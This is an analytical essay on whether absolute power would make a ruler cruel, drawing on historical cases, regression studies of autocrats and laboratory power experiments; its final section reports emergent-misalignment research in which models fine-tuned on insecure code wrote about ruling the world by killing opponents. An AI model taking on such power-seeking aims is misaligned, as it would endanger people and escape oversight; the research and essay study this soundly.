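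This supports the sceptic who thought Hitler might have killed most of humanity if he could. The planners meant to go on destroying peoples after defeating them, which is hard to explain by a ruler's fear of being overthrown. But the 31 million amounted to a little over 1% of the people then alive, and they lived on land that the planners wanted for German farmers. The regime had no comparable scheme for emptying France or South America. To infer from this plan that Hitler would have killed 95% of humanity, we have to assume that he would have come to want everyone else's land as well, or would have hated the rest of humanity as he hated the Jews. The plan is not evidence for either assumption, though either could be true.

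### Ignorance, greed and malice

Herd claims that ignorance and greed caused most of the suffering under dictators. He supports this with an estimate that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did.

Bueno de Mesquita's best example is China's famine of 1959 to 1961. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong tried to raise grain and steel production rapidly. Local officials reported impossible harvests, the state based its share of the grain on those reports, and villagers starved. The government also told people to kill sparrows because they ate grain, although sparrows also eat insects that damage crops. Most estimates put the deaths between 15 and 45 million. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao sincerely wanted to help the poor. If so, accurate information at the start would have saved millions of people.

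But Mao did get some accurate information. In the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the campaign. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of people with similar views. This frightened other officials into silence, and the famine grew worse in 1960. China exported about four million tonnes of grain in 1959, enough to feed some twenty million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

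From that summer on, Mao's ignorance was partly his own doing. Herd thinks a ruler is unlikely to blind himself deliberately, because he would remember telling his AI system to soften the truth. Yet Mao presumably remembered dismissing Peng. His position was different, however, because he had colleagues who might have used the failure to push him aside, while an absolute ruler could admit a mistake without risk. The famine also shows a motive that Herd's list leaves out. Mao was willing to let peasants die for a grand project and his own authority, though he was neither trying to starve them nor getting rich from their grain. Even a ruler with no rivals may have grand projects that he puts ahead of people's lives.

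The tenfold ratio is a poor guide to the character of rulers in general. China had about 650 million people, so one disaster there can cause more deaths than the crimes of dozens of dictators elsewhere. In Nazi Germany the proportions were reversed, since the regime deliberately murdered about six million Jews and let some three million Soviet prisoners of war die, mostly of hunger, disease and exposure. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant Ukrainians to starve in 1932 and 1933. To predict what one person would do with absolute power, we need to know how many rulers acted from malice, which we can't learn from a count of deaths.

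Herd's other example is serfdom in Russia, where nobles owned millions of peasants until 1861. He says his knowledge of the period comes entirely from asking two AI models. By his account, the nobles were selfish but rarely sadistic, and some of the worst abuses happened when an owner faced financial ruin.

The part about money is plausible. Nobles lived off their serfs' labour and dues, and many were deep in debt; by 1859 they had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs. A law of 1803 allowed owners to free whole villages with land, but they freed fewer than 2% of serfs under it in more than half a century. Freeing serfs was expensive, so the low figure mainly shows that few nobles would give up their own comfort for their serfs, which Herd accepts.

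His claim that sadism was rare is much harder to check, because most victims had nobody to tell after Catherine the Great forbade serfs in 1767 to petition the crown against their owners. Even before that, Darya Saltykova, a landowner near Moscow, tortured her serfs for years while officials dismissed their complaints. Two of them got a petition to Catherine in 1762, and in 1768 the authorities found Saltykova guilty of killing 38 people and imprisoned her for life. If those two men had failed, we might never have heard of her. Cases like hers may have been rare, or other serfs may have been unable to report them. Her punishment also shows that serf owners, like camp commandants, had someone above them.

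### Rulers who used great power mildly

People remember Leopold and Mao because of the suffering they caused, so we can't use a list of such men to estimate how often powerful people behave well. We would have to choose rulers by how much power they held and only then look at what they did.

In the third century BC Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent. After he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast, he had an inscription carved in which he reported that his army had killed 100,000 people and carried off 150,000. He declared that he regretted this and would now seek to conquer by righteousness. His inscriptions also describe medical care for people and animals, and wells and shade trees along the roads. Much of what we know about him comes from these inscriptions, which he wrote to impress his subjects. He kept Kalinga, left the expression of regret out of the versions he put up there,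 and warned the forest peoples that he still had the power to punish them. He had also already won his empire. Still, he chose to express remorse when he could have kept boasting of his victories, as other kings did.

What a dictator does with the money he doesn't need for his supporters is better evidence of his wishes than anything he does to stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita believes that few autocrats spend this money on the public, and that most who try have bad ideas about how to help. An excellent adviser could improve the ideas but would be little use to a man like Mobutu, who wanted the money for himself. Among modern autocrats, Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded. A civic-minded ruler may still be ruthless in protecting his own authority. In 1989 Deng sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and soldiers killed hundreds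 of people or more.

Roman emperors are a fairer sample than famous tyrants or reformers, because they all held roughly the same office. Caligula and Nero killed relatives and senators whom they feared or disliked. Antoninus Pius, who became emperor in AD 138 and reigned for 23 years, executed very few people and made masters legally liable for killing their own slaves without cause. Senators wrote most of the histories and judged emperors largely by how they treated senators, so Nero may have been less hated in the provinces than in Rome. Antoninus also still presided over slavery and public executions, which seemed normal to him. But he and Nero both had to pay an army and fear assassins, and they depended on their subjects to about the same degree, so much of the difference in how they ruled probably came from the men themselves.

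## Statistical studies of rulers

Nero and Antoninus held the same office and used it very differently, but we can't tell from two emperors how often that happens. Social scientists have compiled records of hundreds of modern rulers, including those remembered as neither tyrants nor reformers. These records let them compare rulers who answered to a party or parliament with rulers who answered to hardly anyone, and secure rulers with threatened ones.

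### Weaker constraints and worse treatment

Some dictators govern with a party committee or a group of officers who can overrule them. Others make all the important decisions and appointments themselves, which political scientists call *personalist* rule. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used new data on degrees of personalism and found that repression increases as a dictator takes more power for himself.

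This supports cousin_it's view that people fare worse as power becomes more absolute. Every regime in the comparison is a dictatorship, so differences between democracies and dictatorships can't explain the result. But a dictator who gathers power has to push aside generals and party bosses, which gives them a reason to want him gone. He may become more repressive because nobody can restrain him, or because he has made more enemies. Only the first reason would apply to an absolute ruler, since he would have no enemies worth fearing.

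Oil income is a better test of dependence. A government funded by taxes loses money when it kills or imprisons taxpayers, but one funded by oil loses very little. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, therefore expected oil states to be more repressive. They studied 141 countries from 1977 to 1999, scoring from 0 to 8 how often each government killed people without trial, tortured them, made them disappear or jailed them for their politics. Their model accounted for each country's income, population, level of democracy, wars, violent dissent and abuse in the previous year.

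The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the probability of each score. An oil exporter is a country that earns more than a third of its export revenue from fuel.

| Abuse score | Effect of being an oil exporter | Effect of going from the lowest to the highest oil and gas income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least abuse) | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −5.8 | −20.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
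| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 (most abuse) | +0.1 | +3.7 |

Being an oil exporter makes a moderately bad score somewhat more likely but hardly changes the chance of the worst one. The estimated effects of oil and gas income are larger, partly because they come from comparing the two most extreme cases in the data, but they are less reliable. When DeMeritt and Young allowed for the possibility that the Middle East and North Africa are more repressive for other reasons, the effect of being an exporter remained clear on all three measures of abuse they tried, while the effect of income remained clear on only one.

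Oil may also make rulers harsher for a reason unrelated to whether they depend on their people. It makes office more valuable, so a ruler has more to lose if he falls, and other researchers have explained censorship in oil-rich states this way. The regressions can't separate the two explanations. An absolute ruler would not need taxpayers, but he also couldn't lose office. The finding is therefore a reason to worry about him if oil rulers are repressive because they don't need their people, but it has little bearing on him if they are repressive because they are protecting a valuable office.

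DeMeritt and Young suggest that oil has little effect on the worst scores because severe repression tends to provoke a revolt later, which even a rich ruler wants to avoid. An absolute ruler could ignore that danger, but he would also lose the usual motive for repression, which is to stop people from threatening his rule. The scores do not help estimate the chance of mass killing, because a government that kills hundreds of people can get the same score as one that kills hundreds of thousands.

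One of their checks weakens the case for extrapolating cousin_it's trend. They separately estimated the effect of each level on a common democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10. Governments that scored 6 or more abused people less, but between −10 and 0 the level made no detectable difference. A straight line through all the countries would slope towards worse treatment as constraint weakens, although the least democratic half of the scale shows no such slope. Frantz and colleagues, however, found that dictatorships treated people worse the more one man dominated the regime. Whether the trend continues among the least constrained rulers therefore seems to depend on which constraint we measure.

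### How much depends on the ruler himself

If constraints prevent rulers from doing what they want, replacing one ruler with another should matter more where constraints are weak. Ordinary changes of leader are a poor test of this, because a slump can bring a leader down and the economy may then recover on its own. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, looked at leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 and had enough data to use 57. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after.

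Growth varies a great deal anyway, so they had to check whether it changed more than usual. Let σ be the standard deviation of a country's growth from year to year (a measure of its typical swing) and *T* the number of years in each average. Let θ be the standard deviation of the rulers' own effects on growth. If each ruler's effect is unrelated to his predecessor's, the variance of the change in growth is

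2σ²/*T* + 2θ²

The first term is ordinary noise, and the second comes from replacing one ruler with another. Dividing the total by the noise gives

*J* = 1 + *T*θ²/σ²

which would equal 1 if rulers made no difference. Jones and Olken estimated *J* at 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats. With σ at about 6 percentage points and *T* at 5, θ is about 1.5 points of growth a year for all leaders and 2.1 for autocrats. Over twenty years, an extra 2.1 points a year would make a country about half as rich again.

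The study of 57 leaders' deaths detected no effect on economic growth when democratic leaders died. Among autocrats, it found strong effects in countries without political parties and none in countries with them. The effects were also much stronger where there was no legislature. One example is Samora Machel, who ruled Mozambique as a one-party state and nationalised all private land. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year during his rule and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Across all 57 deaths, average growth hardly changed, because some countries did better after losing their leader and others did worse. The study therefore supports the view that an unconstrained ruler's own qualities matter a great deal, but it doesn't imply that such rulers are usually bad.

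Growth is also a poor measure of what a ruler wants. Machel may have wanted Mozambicans to prosper as much as his successor did but chosen worse policies. Seth Herd's honest adviser could correct a ruler's mistakes but not his wishes, and we can't tell how much of θ comes from mistakes and how much from wishes. Jones and Olken also looked at wars, which are closer to our question. They found no unusual change in civil or foreign wars after leaders died, but could easily have missed a real effect because wars are so rare.

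A clear effect among autocrats and no clear effect among democrats doesn't prove that the two groups differ. Only 22 of the deaths were in democracies, perhaps too few to reveal an effect. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) uses a much larger sample of about 1,100 leaders in 125 countries between 1951 and 2014, however their rule ended. It estimates the standard deviation of leaders' effects at 1.35 points a year in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a gap small enough to be due to chance. However, it classifies each country only once for the whole period and counts those that switched between systems as autocracies, which may have hidden part of a real difference. The evidence still suggests that rulers matter more when constraints are weak, but it is weaker than the deaths alone would indicate.

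Easterly and Pennings also tried to work out which leaders had helped or harmed growth. Of the 646 who had served at least three years and had complete records, they could distinguish only 44 from the average. To see why, suppose an autocrat rules for six years. If we ignore lasting differences between countries, the proportion of the variation in such growth records that comes from the rulers themselves is

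θ²/(θ² + σ²/*T*)

With their figures for autocracies (θ = 1.35 and σ = 5.0), this is about 30%. For democracies, where growth is steadier (θ = 1.04 and σ = 2.6), it is about 49%. We can therefore infer less about an autocrat from his country's growth, even if he has more influence on it.

This is a reason not to generalise from a hand-picked dictator. Mobutu is among the 18 leaders with a clearly harmful effect on growth, and Lee Kuan Yew is among the 26 with a clearly good one. But Deng Xiaoping is on neither list, because China's growth was erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are among the harmful leaders, partly because Europe was growing faster than the United States while they were in office. The growth figures may also be wrong. Easterly and Pennings cite a study that used satellite images of night-time lights to show that autocracies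 exaggerate their growth.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects*, used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to count the autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast or slowly, and compared the totals with what chance would produce. Autocrats whose countries grew fast were no more common than chance would predict, while those whose countries grew slowly were significantly more common. The fast-growing countries had been growing about as fast before these autocrats took power, so the autocrats do not seem to have caused the growth.

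Growth fell after the unsuccessful autocrats took power. This fall is less convincing evidence, because Rizio and Skali selected these rulers for slow economic growth during their rule, which makes a fall likely whatever the cause. Selecting the successful autocrats for fast growth should likewise have produced a rise, so the absence of a rise is better evidence.

The preponderance of harmful autocrats may be due more to how economies work than to what rulers want, because it is easier to ruin an economy than to build one. Jean-Bédel Bokassa spent an estimated $30 million of public money on crowning himself emperor of Central Africa in 1977. He could do this without anyone's cooperation, but to make the country rich, he would have needed millions of people to work and invest, and to trust him not to take the proceeds. A ruler whose machines did all the work wouldn't need people's labor or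 trust to create wealth.

Researchers disagree about whether autocrats differ from one another more than democratic leaders do. Rizio and Skali describe an earlier study in which Easterly found that the quality of leaders varied less in autocracies than in democracies.

### Years in office and security

Herd expects a ruler to become a better person over decades of safety, while Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely suggests the opposite. Jones and Olken could partly test both ideas. Economic growth should improve most after the death of a long-serving ruler if rulers get worse over time, and slow most if they get better. Neither a leader's age nor his years in office predicted how growth changed after his death, and this was also true of autocrats.

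However, the test could detect only a large effect. With σ at 6 points, noise alone gives the difference between two five-year averages a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. If we split the 57 leaders who died into those with shorter and longer rule, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 2 points a year. A study of this size would probably miss an effect of long rule on growth of one point a year in either direction.

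Clague and colleagues (1996), cited by Jones and Olken, found that property and contract rights improve the longer an autocrat has been in power, which is more favourable to Herd. But Mancur Olson's bandit would also protect property if he expected to go on taxing it, without becoming any kinder. Some of the worst rulers may lose power early, so those who last could look better even if none of them has changed. Easterly and Pennings estimate that when growth is one percentage point lower, the chance that a country changes its leader that year rises by half a percentage point. This made little difference to their results, but it might matter more in a study of how rulers treat people.

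Years in office are only a rough guide to security, because a dictator in his thirtieth year may be ill and surrounded by men who hope to replace him. DeMeritt and Young used a direct estimate of each leader's risk of losing office. Leaders at greater risk generally had worse records of abuse, as Herd would expect, but the difference was clear in only two of six versions of the analysis.

The link between violent dissent and abuse was more consistent. Governments that faced more riots, guerrilla attacks and assassinations were more abusive in all six versions. This fits Herd's view that fear causes much of the cruelty. But repression also provokes dissent, so the influence probably runs both ways. The link is also weak evidence of how a ruler treats people who have never threatened him.

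Security can also make it easier for a ruler to do harm. If a new dictator tries to arrest his generals, they may arrest him first. Once he controls the secret police, he can purge them at little risk. Stalin had defeated his main rivals for the leadership by the end of the 1920s, which left him much safer than he had been as one contender among several. The worst of his purges came later, in 1937 and 1938, when his police shot about 680,000 people.

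Some historians think Stalin wanted to get rid of possible traitors before a war with Germany or Japan. If so, he killed out of fear, and a ruler nobody could overthrow wouldn't have the same reason. But most of Stalin's victims had posed no danger to him. Someone so suspicious might go on seeing plots even when no plot could succeed, unless he believed an adviser who told him he was safe.

Herd is right that no past ruler's power was truly secure, so none of these studies can refute or directly support him. If rulers behave better as their fear decreases, safer rulers should behave somewhat better than others, and the weak results on years in office and insecurity count slightly against him. He could answer that the benefit appears only when fear disappears completely, but he would have to defend that claim with evidence about human psychology, because no ruler in these records has been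 free of fear.

### From the strongest dictators to absolute power

Most dictators have had much more to fear from their own colleagues than from the public. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, elites in the military and government have removed most of the dictators who fell, while mass uprisings occur in fewer than 4% of the years under autocratic rule. Nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign. A ruler may therefore have nearly absolute power over ordinary people and still fear the elites around him.

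Rulers often had good reason to fear being killed. Jones and Olken counted 105 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, including 28 who were assassinated. Plotters killed another 21, not included in the 105, during coups. About 39% of these 126 leaders were therefore killed by other people. Even Mao, who ruled more than a fifth of humanity, needed peasants to grow grain and an army to keep him in power, and he faced two foreign rivals with far more nuclear weapons than he had.

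The usual scales do not capture how much a world conqueror would differ from past rulers. He would score −10 on the scale of democracy, the same as the kings of Saudi Arabia, so a statistical model that used only this score would treat him as an ordinary case. Only measures of a ruler's dependence on others and security in power would place him outside the convex hull of the data.

Pessimists and optimists have to make different assumptions about what happens beyond that boundary. A pessimistic forecast assumes that personal rule remains linked to repression even when the ruler has no rivals left to fear. It also assumes that oil is linked to abuse because it makes rulers less dependent on their people, rather than because they fear losing office, since an absolute ruler would have no such fear. Herd's optimistic forecast assumes that abuse keeps falling as a ruler's insecurity falls to zero,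 and that this improvement outweighs any harm from the ruler no longer needing anyone.

Applying the finding that autocrats' personal qualities affect a country's growth to a world conqueror takes fewer assumptions. A ruler's own qualities only have to keep mattering when nobody can restrain him, and it is hard to see why absolute power would make them matter less. The finding doesn't have to show whether rulers beyond the observed range would be kind or cruel. If personal qualities do still matter, two absolute rulers could differ far more in how they treat humanity than two prime ministers would.

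## Experiments that give people or AI models power over others

Every ruler in the historical record had something to fear, and nearly all needed other people's labour. A psychologist can remove both conditions by giving a volunteer control over a stranger who can't refuse or retaliate and is of no use to the volunteer. Within the experiment, the volunteer's power is close to absolute, but it covers only a few dollars and lasts about an hour.

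### Absolute power over ten dollars

In a *dictator game*, one volunteer receives some money, often ten dollars, and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel pooled 616 versions of the game and found that dictators gave away 28% on average. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the money equally, and 5% gave it all away.

Taken at face value, this giving implies far more goodwill than Seth Herd's forecast requires. In the earlier model of a ruler with logarithmic satisfaction, a person who gives away a share of 0.28 must care about the recipient with a weight *a* of 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. Herd's argument can work with a weight of 0.01 or less. But people who give a stranger $2.80 in a laboratory seldom do so in the street, so the game itself probably causes some of the giving.

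John List, another economist, tested this in 2007. He gave two players $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give or keep the extra money, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something, and when they could take all $5, only 10% did. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar drop in 2008. Dictators who can only give or keep money may assume that the experimenter expects them to give.

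A world ruler could take anything from anyone, so List's version with taking is closer to his situation. When List had both players earn their money first, most dictators neither gave nor took, so the experiment doesn't imply that most people would rob everyone. This restraint matters to Herd's argument, which only works if the ruler lets people keep what they already have.

List's dictators gained whatever they took. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) tested whether people are cruel even when they gain nothing, by letting pairs of players destroy each other's money. When players had no reason to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. Some of this may have been boredom or curiosity, since destroying money was the only thing they could do, just as giving is in the usual dictator game. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people who are safe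 and have nothing to gain will always leave others alone.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) tested something close to Herd's honest adviser. They had dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other player, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. The researchers then hid the other player's payoff from a new group, who could reveal it at no cost by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click. In the games where taking the $6 hurt the other player, most dictators took it. Some people who would share if they knew the other player's payoff apparently prefer not to know it. The groups were small (19 and 32 dictators), but the result fits cousin_it's warning that good advice helps only a ruler who is willing to hear it.

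### More power and more selfishness

A dictator game shows how people use power but not whether having more of it changes them. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly gave some leaders more power than others, in the form of more followers or more ways to divide the money.

Their first experiment involved 478 Swiss business students, 162 of them as leaders. A leader with one follower could accept a default of 220 points for himself and 190 for the follower. He could also give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take 50 extra points and leave the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option that gave them 150 extra points while their followers lost 180 in total. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was paired with whom. The table gives the estimated chance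 that a leader chose a selfish option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were twice as likely to be selfish as the least powerful. Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a formula for a leader's satisfaction:

*L* + *lx* − β · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the money he starts with, *x* is how far he shifts the split in his own favour, and *l* is what each unit of that shift earns him. *n* is the largest shift people consider acceptable, and β is the discomfort he feels for each unit beyond it. He goes beyond *n* only if *l* is greater than β. In this account, power lowers β because powerful people are less troubled by what others expect and less aware of how their decisions affect other people.

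The results also fit explanations in which the leader's conscience stays the same. Breaking a norm may make a person feel like a cheat to the same degree whether he takes a little or a lot. If avoiding that feeling is worth 100 points to him, he will turn down 50 extra points but accept 150. The fourth option also gave leaders a second selfish option, so a leader who chose at random would have been selfish half the time instead of a third.

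Adding followers spread the harm more thinly, because the ordinary selfish option always took 60 points from the followers in total. A lone follower lost all 60, while each of three lost only 20. A leader who thinks about what one person will lose, and doesn't add up the losses, will find it easier to be selfish with three followers than with one. A ruler who took one dollar from everybody on Earth would be an extreme case of this.

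If power itself weakens conscience, an absolute ruler should be the worst of all. If instead most people will do wrong for a large enough gain, he may be less dangerous, because someone who already owns everything has little left to gain by taking more.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders over time. Before assigning roles, they asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% said he should choose the selfish option, and everyone heard the result. The researchers then made 168 students leaders for fifteen rounds, each starting with one follower. After five rounds they gave 72 of the leaders two more followers each, and after ten rounds they let the same 72 choose the very selfish option.

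Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with little power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the more powerful group was slightly more selfish before it received any extra power. The change over time is better evidence. For the more powerful group, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers and then to 39% with the new option. For the other group, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Most of the increase came when the prize tripled, as we would expect if many leaders would act selfishly only for a large enough reward.

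This experiment also shows how little we can infer from what people say they would do with power. The leaders had privately described how a responsible leader would behave, heard that nearly everyone agreed, and then mostly failed to behave that way. They earned $59 on average, so they had more at stake than players in most dictator games, though none could have become rich.

### Managers with the power to fire people

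*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a 1972 experiment by the psychologist David Kipnis and reports an attempt to repeat it. Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers remotely. Half of the students could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while the other half could only persuade them. The students with these powers relied on persuasion alone in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker, or 16%. The others had no alternative to persuasion, so this comparison shows only that people use powers they have.

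The managers' opinions of their workers are more informative. Managers with power rated their workers' abilities and value to the company lower than the other managers did, and were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to pay rather than to their own motivation. When asked if they would like to meet a worker over coffee, five of the 14 powerful managers (35%) said yes, compared with 11 of the 14 others (79%).

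If the result is real, it bears on the hope that a ruler will want people's company and respect. A ruler who can make people obey may stop believing that they do anything willingly, and so take less pleasure in their praise. He might then try harder to win sincere affection or lose interest in people altogether. The managers' answers about coffee weakly suggest that he would lose interest.

MacLellan's repetition had only seven participants, so it can't settle whether Kipnis was right. Only two of the 28 messages they sent to imaginary workers contained a threat, which MacLellan took as a sign that managers had become less willing to use power since 1972. But he counted only punishments as using power. Kipnis would also have counted offering raises, and all four participants who could offer raises did so. Three of the seven participants openly questioned whether the workers existed.

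A field experiment described by the LSE followed 108 managers in their jobs for ten working days and used an exercise to make them feel powerful on half of those days. It compared each manager's behavior on days with and without the exercise, so differences between kind and unkind managers can't explain the results. The researchers thought their findings largely fit Lord Acton's saying that power corrupts. But the exercise changed how powerful the managers felt without changing what they could do to anyone. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) defines power as having the discretion and means to enforce one's will over others, and a person who merely feels powerful may have neither.

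### Which people become more selfish

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Even among the most powerful leaders in Bendahan's study, about one in five never broke the norm they had endorsed, although nobody could have stopped or punished them.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues argue that power makes people act more on the values they already have. They measured *moral identity*, which is how important traits such as being caring and fair are to someone's self-image. In a laboratory experiment, students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then chose how many points, from 0 to 10, to take from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about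 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

This fits the statistical evidence that a ruler's own qualities matter more when nobody restrains him, and offers some support for Herd, who expects a secure ruler's conduct to depend on his character. However, remembering power for a few minutes is very different from holding it, and the gap of two points out of ten is modest. MacLellan describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which Serena Chen and colleagues let people divide work between themselves and someone absent. Those who thought of relationships as exchanges gave the other person more of the work, while those who felt responsible for others took on more themselves.

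Bendahan and colleagues found that good character offered less protection. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty were less selfish at first, but extra power made them worse by about as much as it did everyone else. The two teams' results don't strictly conflict, because honesty and moral identity are different traits and the teams used different kinds of power. But Bendahan's leaders controlled other people's money, so their experiment is the better guide to what happens when a decent person gets real power.

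In the same experiment, extra power increased selfishness more than twice as strongly in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) proposed that power makes people with high testosterone feel more entitled, and that entitlement leads to corruption. One study of 168 students is a weak basis for predictions about rulers. Men in the sample also had over five times as much testosterone as women, so the effects of sex and testosterone are hard to separate.

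Respect may also matter. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes research by Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky on people who have power but little status. The researchers argue that low status feels threatening and that power frees people to act on that feeling, so someone who has power without respect may humiliate those beneath him. A world ruler could force people to bow, but he might still suspect that they despised him. He could resent them for it even if they were unable to harm him, which is a problem for the view that safety removes most motives for cruelty.

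Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, and many studied business. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, which MacLellan also describes, nurses cooperated considerably more than business and economics students. An average from business students may therefore overstate how selfish an ordinary person would be. It may be more accurate for someone who seeks power, though that depends on what kind of people seek it.

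### Secure and insecure leaders

Testing Herd's claim that secure power "purifies" requires a different kind of experiment, comparing people who have the same power but differ in whether they can lose it. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five such experiments, and *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes how they worked. The researchers told some participants that they would lead a group, direct its work and decide the other members' rewards. They told others the same but added that the roles might change during the session. A third set worked in groups of equals.

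Each leader also heard that one group member was especially good at the task. A leader who wanted the group to do well would give this person an important job, but an insecure leader might see them as a rival. In one experiment, the group had to build a puzzle, and insecure leaders with a strong desire for dominance tended to have the best puzzle-builder time the others. In another, such leaders sent the skilled member away and kept an inept one. In a third, they withheld useful clues from the group.

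Secure leaders did none of this, even if they enjoyed ordering people about, and neither did insecure leaders who mainly wanted admiration. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. This is the laboratory result most favourable to Herd. In later experiments, Mead and Maner (2012, *On keeping your enemies close*) similarly found that dominant leaders tried to stay near people who threatened their position. In one, such leaders placed their chair about 5 inches from a skilled subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches in a group of equals.

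The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from one research group. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments in 2015, only about 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result. Findings that depended on a combination of two conditions, as this one does on dominance and insecurity, were successfully repeated less often than simpler ones. Several experiments from the same laboratory are stronger evidence than one, but an independent repetition with a large sample would be more convincing.

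Even if the pattern is real, it supports only part of Herd's view. Secure leaders behaved about as well as members of a group of equals, so security did not seem to have made them better than other people. They also had little reason to behave badly. Maner and Mead had told them to help the group succeed. Once their position was safe, they had nothing to gain by sabotaging its best member, and they faced no other temptation.

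The leaders in Bendahan's experiment were also secure, because no follower could remove them or take revenge. They still took more when they had more power, because it earned them money. The dictators in List's experiment were just as safe, and many stopped giving once they could take. Together these results suggest that security stops people from harming others out of fear but not out of greed. If so, how well an absolute ruler would treat people depends heavily on whether they have anything he still wants.

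Maner and Mead also found that insecure, dominant leaders stopped undermining their own group when it was competing against a rival group, presumably because they needed its best members to win. An absolute ruler would have no rival group, so this reason to value talented people would disappear along with the fear of being replaced by them.

No experiment has varied both how much leaders need their group and how much they fear it over a wide range, although researchers could do so fairly cheaply. They might tell some leaders that their pay depended on the group's work and others that it didn't, then tell half of each set that the group could vote them out. This would create combinations that are missing among real rulers, who tend to be less secure when they depend less on their subjects. However, the experiment would still involve only small sums of money and last a single afternoon.

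### AI models in the same position

Researchers can put the same questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play economic games and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people. In the dictator game, the newer version was more generous than the typical person. A year later, one of Davidson's commenters looked at similar work and guessed that Anthropic's model Claude was probably more altruistic in such games than the median Western human, and that most other models were about as altruistic as people or slightly less so.

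The commenter also pointed out the main weakness of these comparisons, which is that a model neither gains nor loses money and would have no use for it anyway. It sacrifices nothing by giving away half of an imaginary ten dollars, so the result resembles a person's answer to a questionnaire. Models have also trained on a lot of text about these famous games, including descriptions of what fair-minded players do.

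Jan Betley and colleagues asked a model directly about absolute power in a 2025 study of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. They then repeatedly asked it eight open questions. In one, they told the model that it was now ruler of the world and asked for its ideas.

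The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the eight questions. The fine-tuned version gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and some of its answers about ruling the world involved killing its opponents. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions. The effect largely vanished when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class, so learning to write unsafe code doesn't by itself explain the change.

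In a version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues reported harmful answers in up to about half of cases, with the highest rates in the more recent GPT-4.1. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned other models on bad medical advice and similar material and found rates of up to 40%, even in some very small models.

The rate of zero before fine-tuning is mildly reassuring, but it covers only what the model writes about ruling the world in an obviously imaginary setting. The large change after fine-tuning is more informative. Training unrelated to power changed what the model wrote about using it, so the earlier kind answers did not come from a disposition that was hard to change.

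Another of Davidson's commenters asked Claude whether a later version of itself might serve for a limited term as a "guardian" branch of a world government. Claude wrote that it would be very reluctant, would want strong checks on its power and would work to hand control back. It also listed the risk that power might corrupt its values. These are excellent answers, but people and models both know what a responsible leader is supposed to say. Bendahan's students also gave excellent answers before they had power, and most of those who then received extra power acted against what they had said.

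### Subjects who know it is a test

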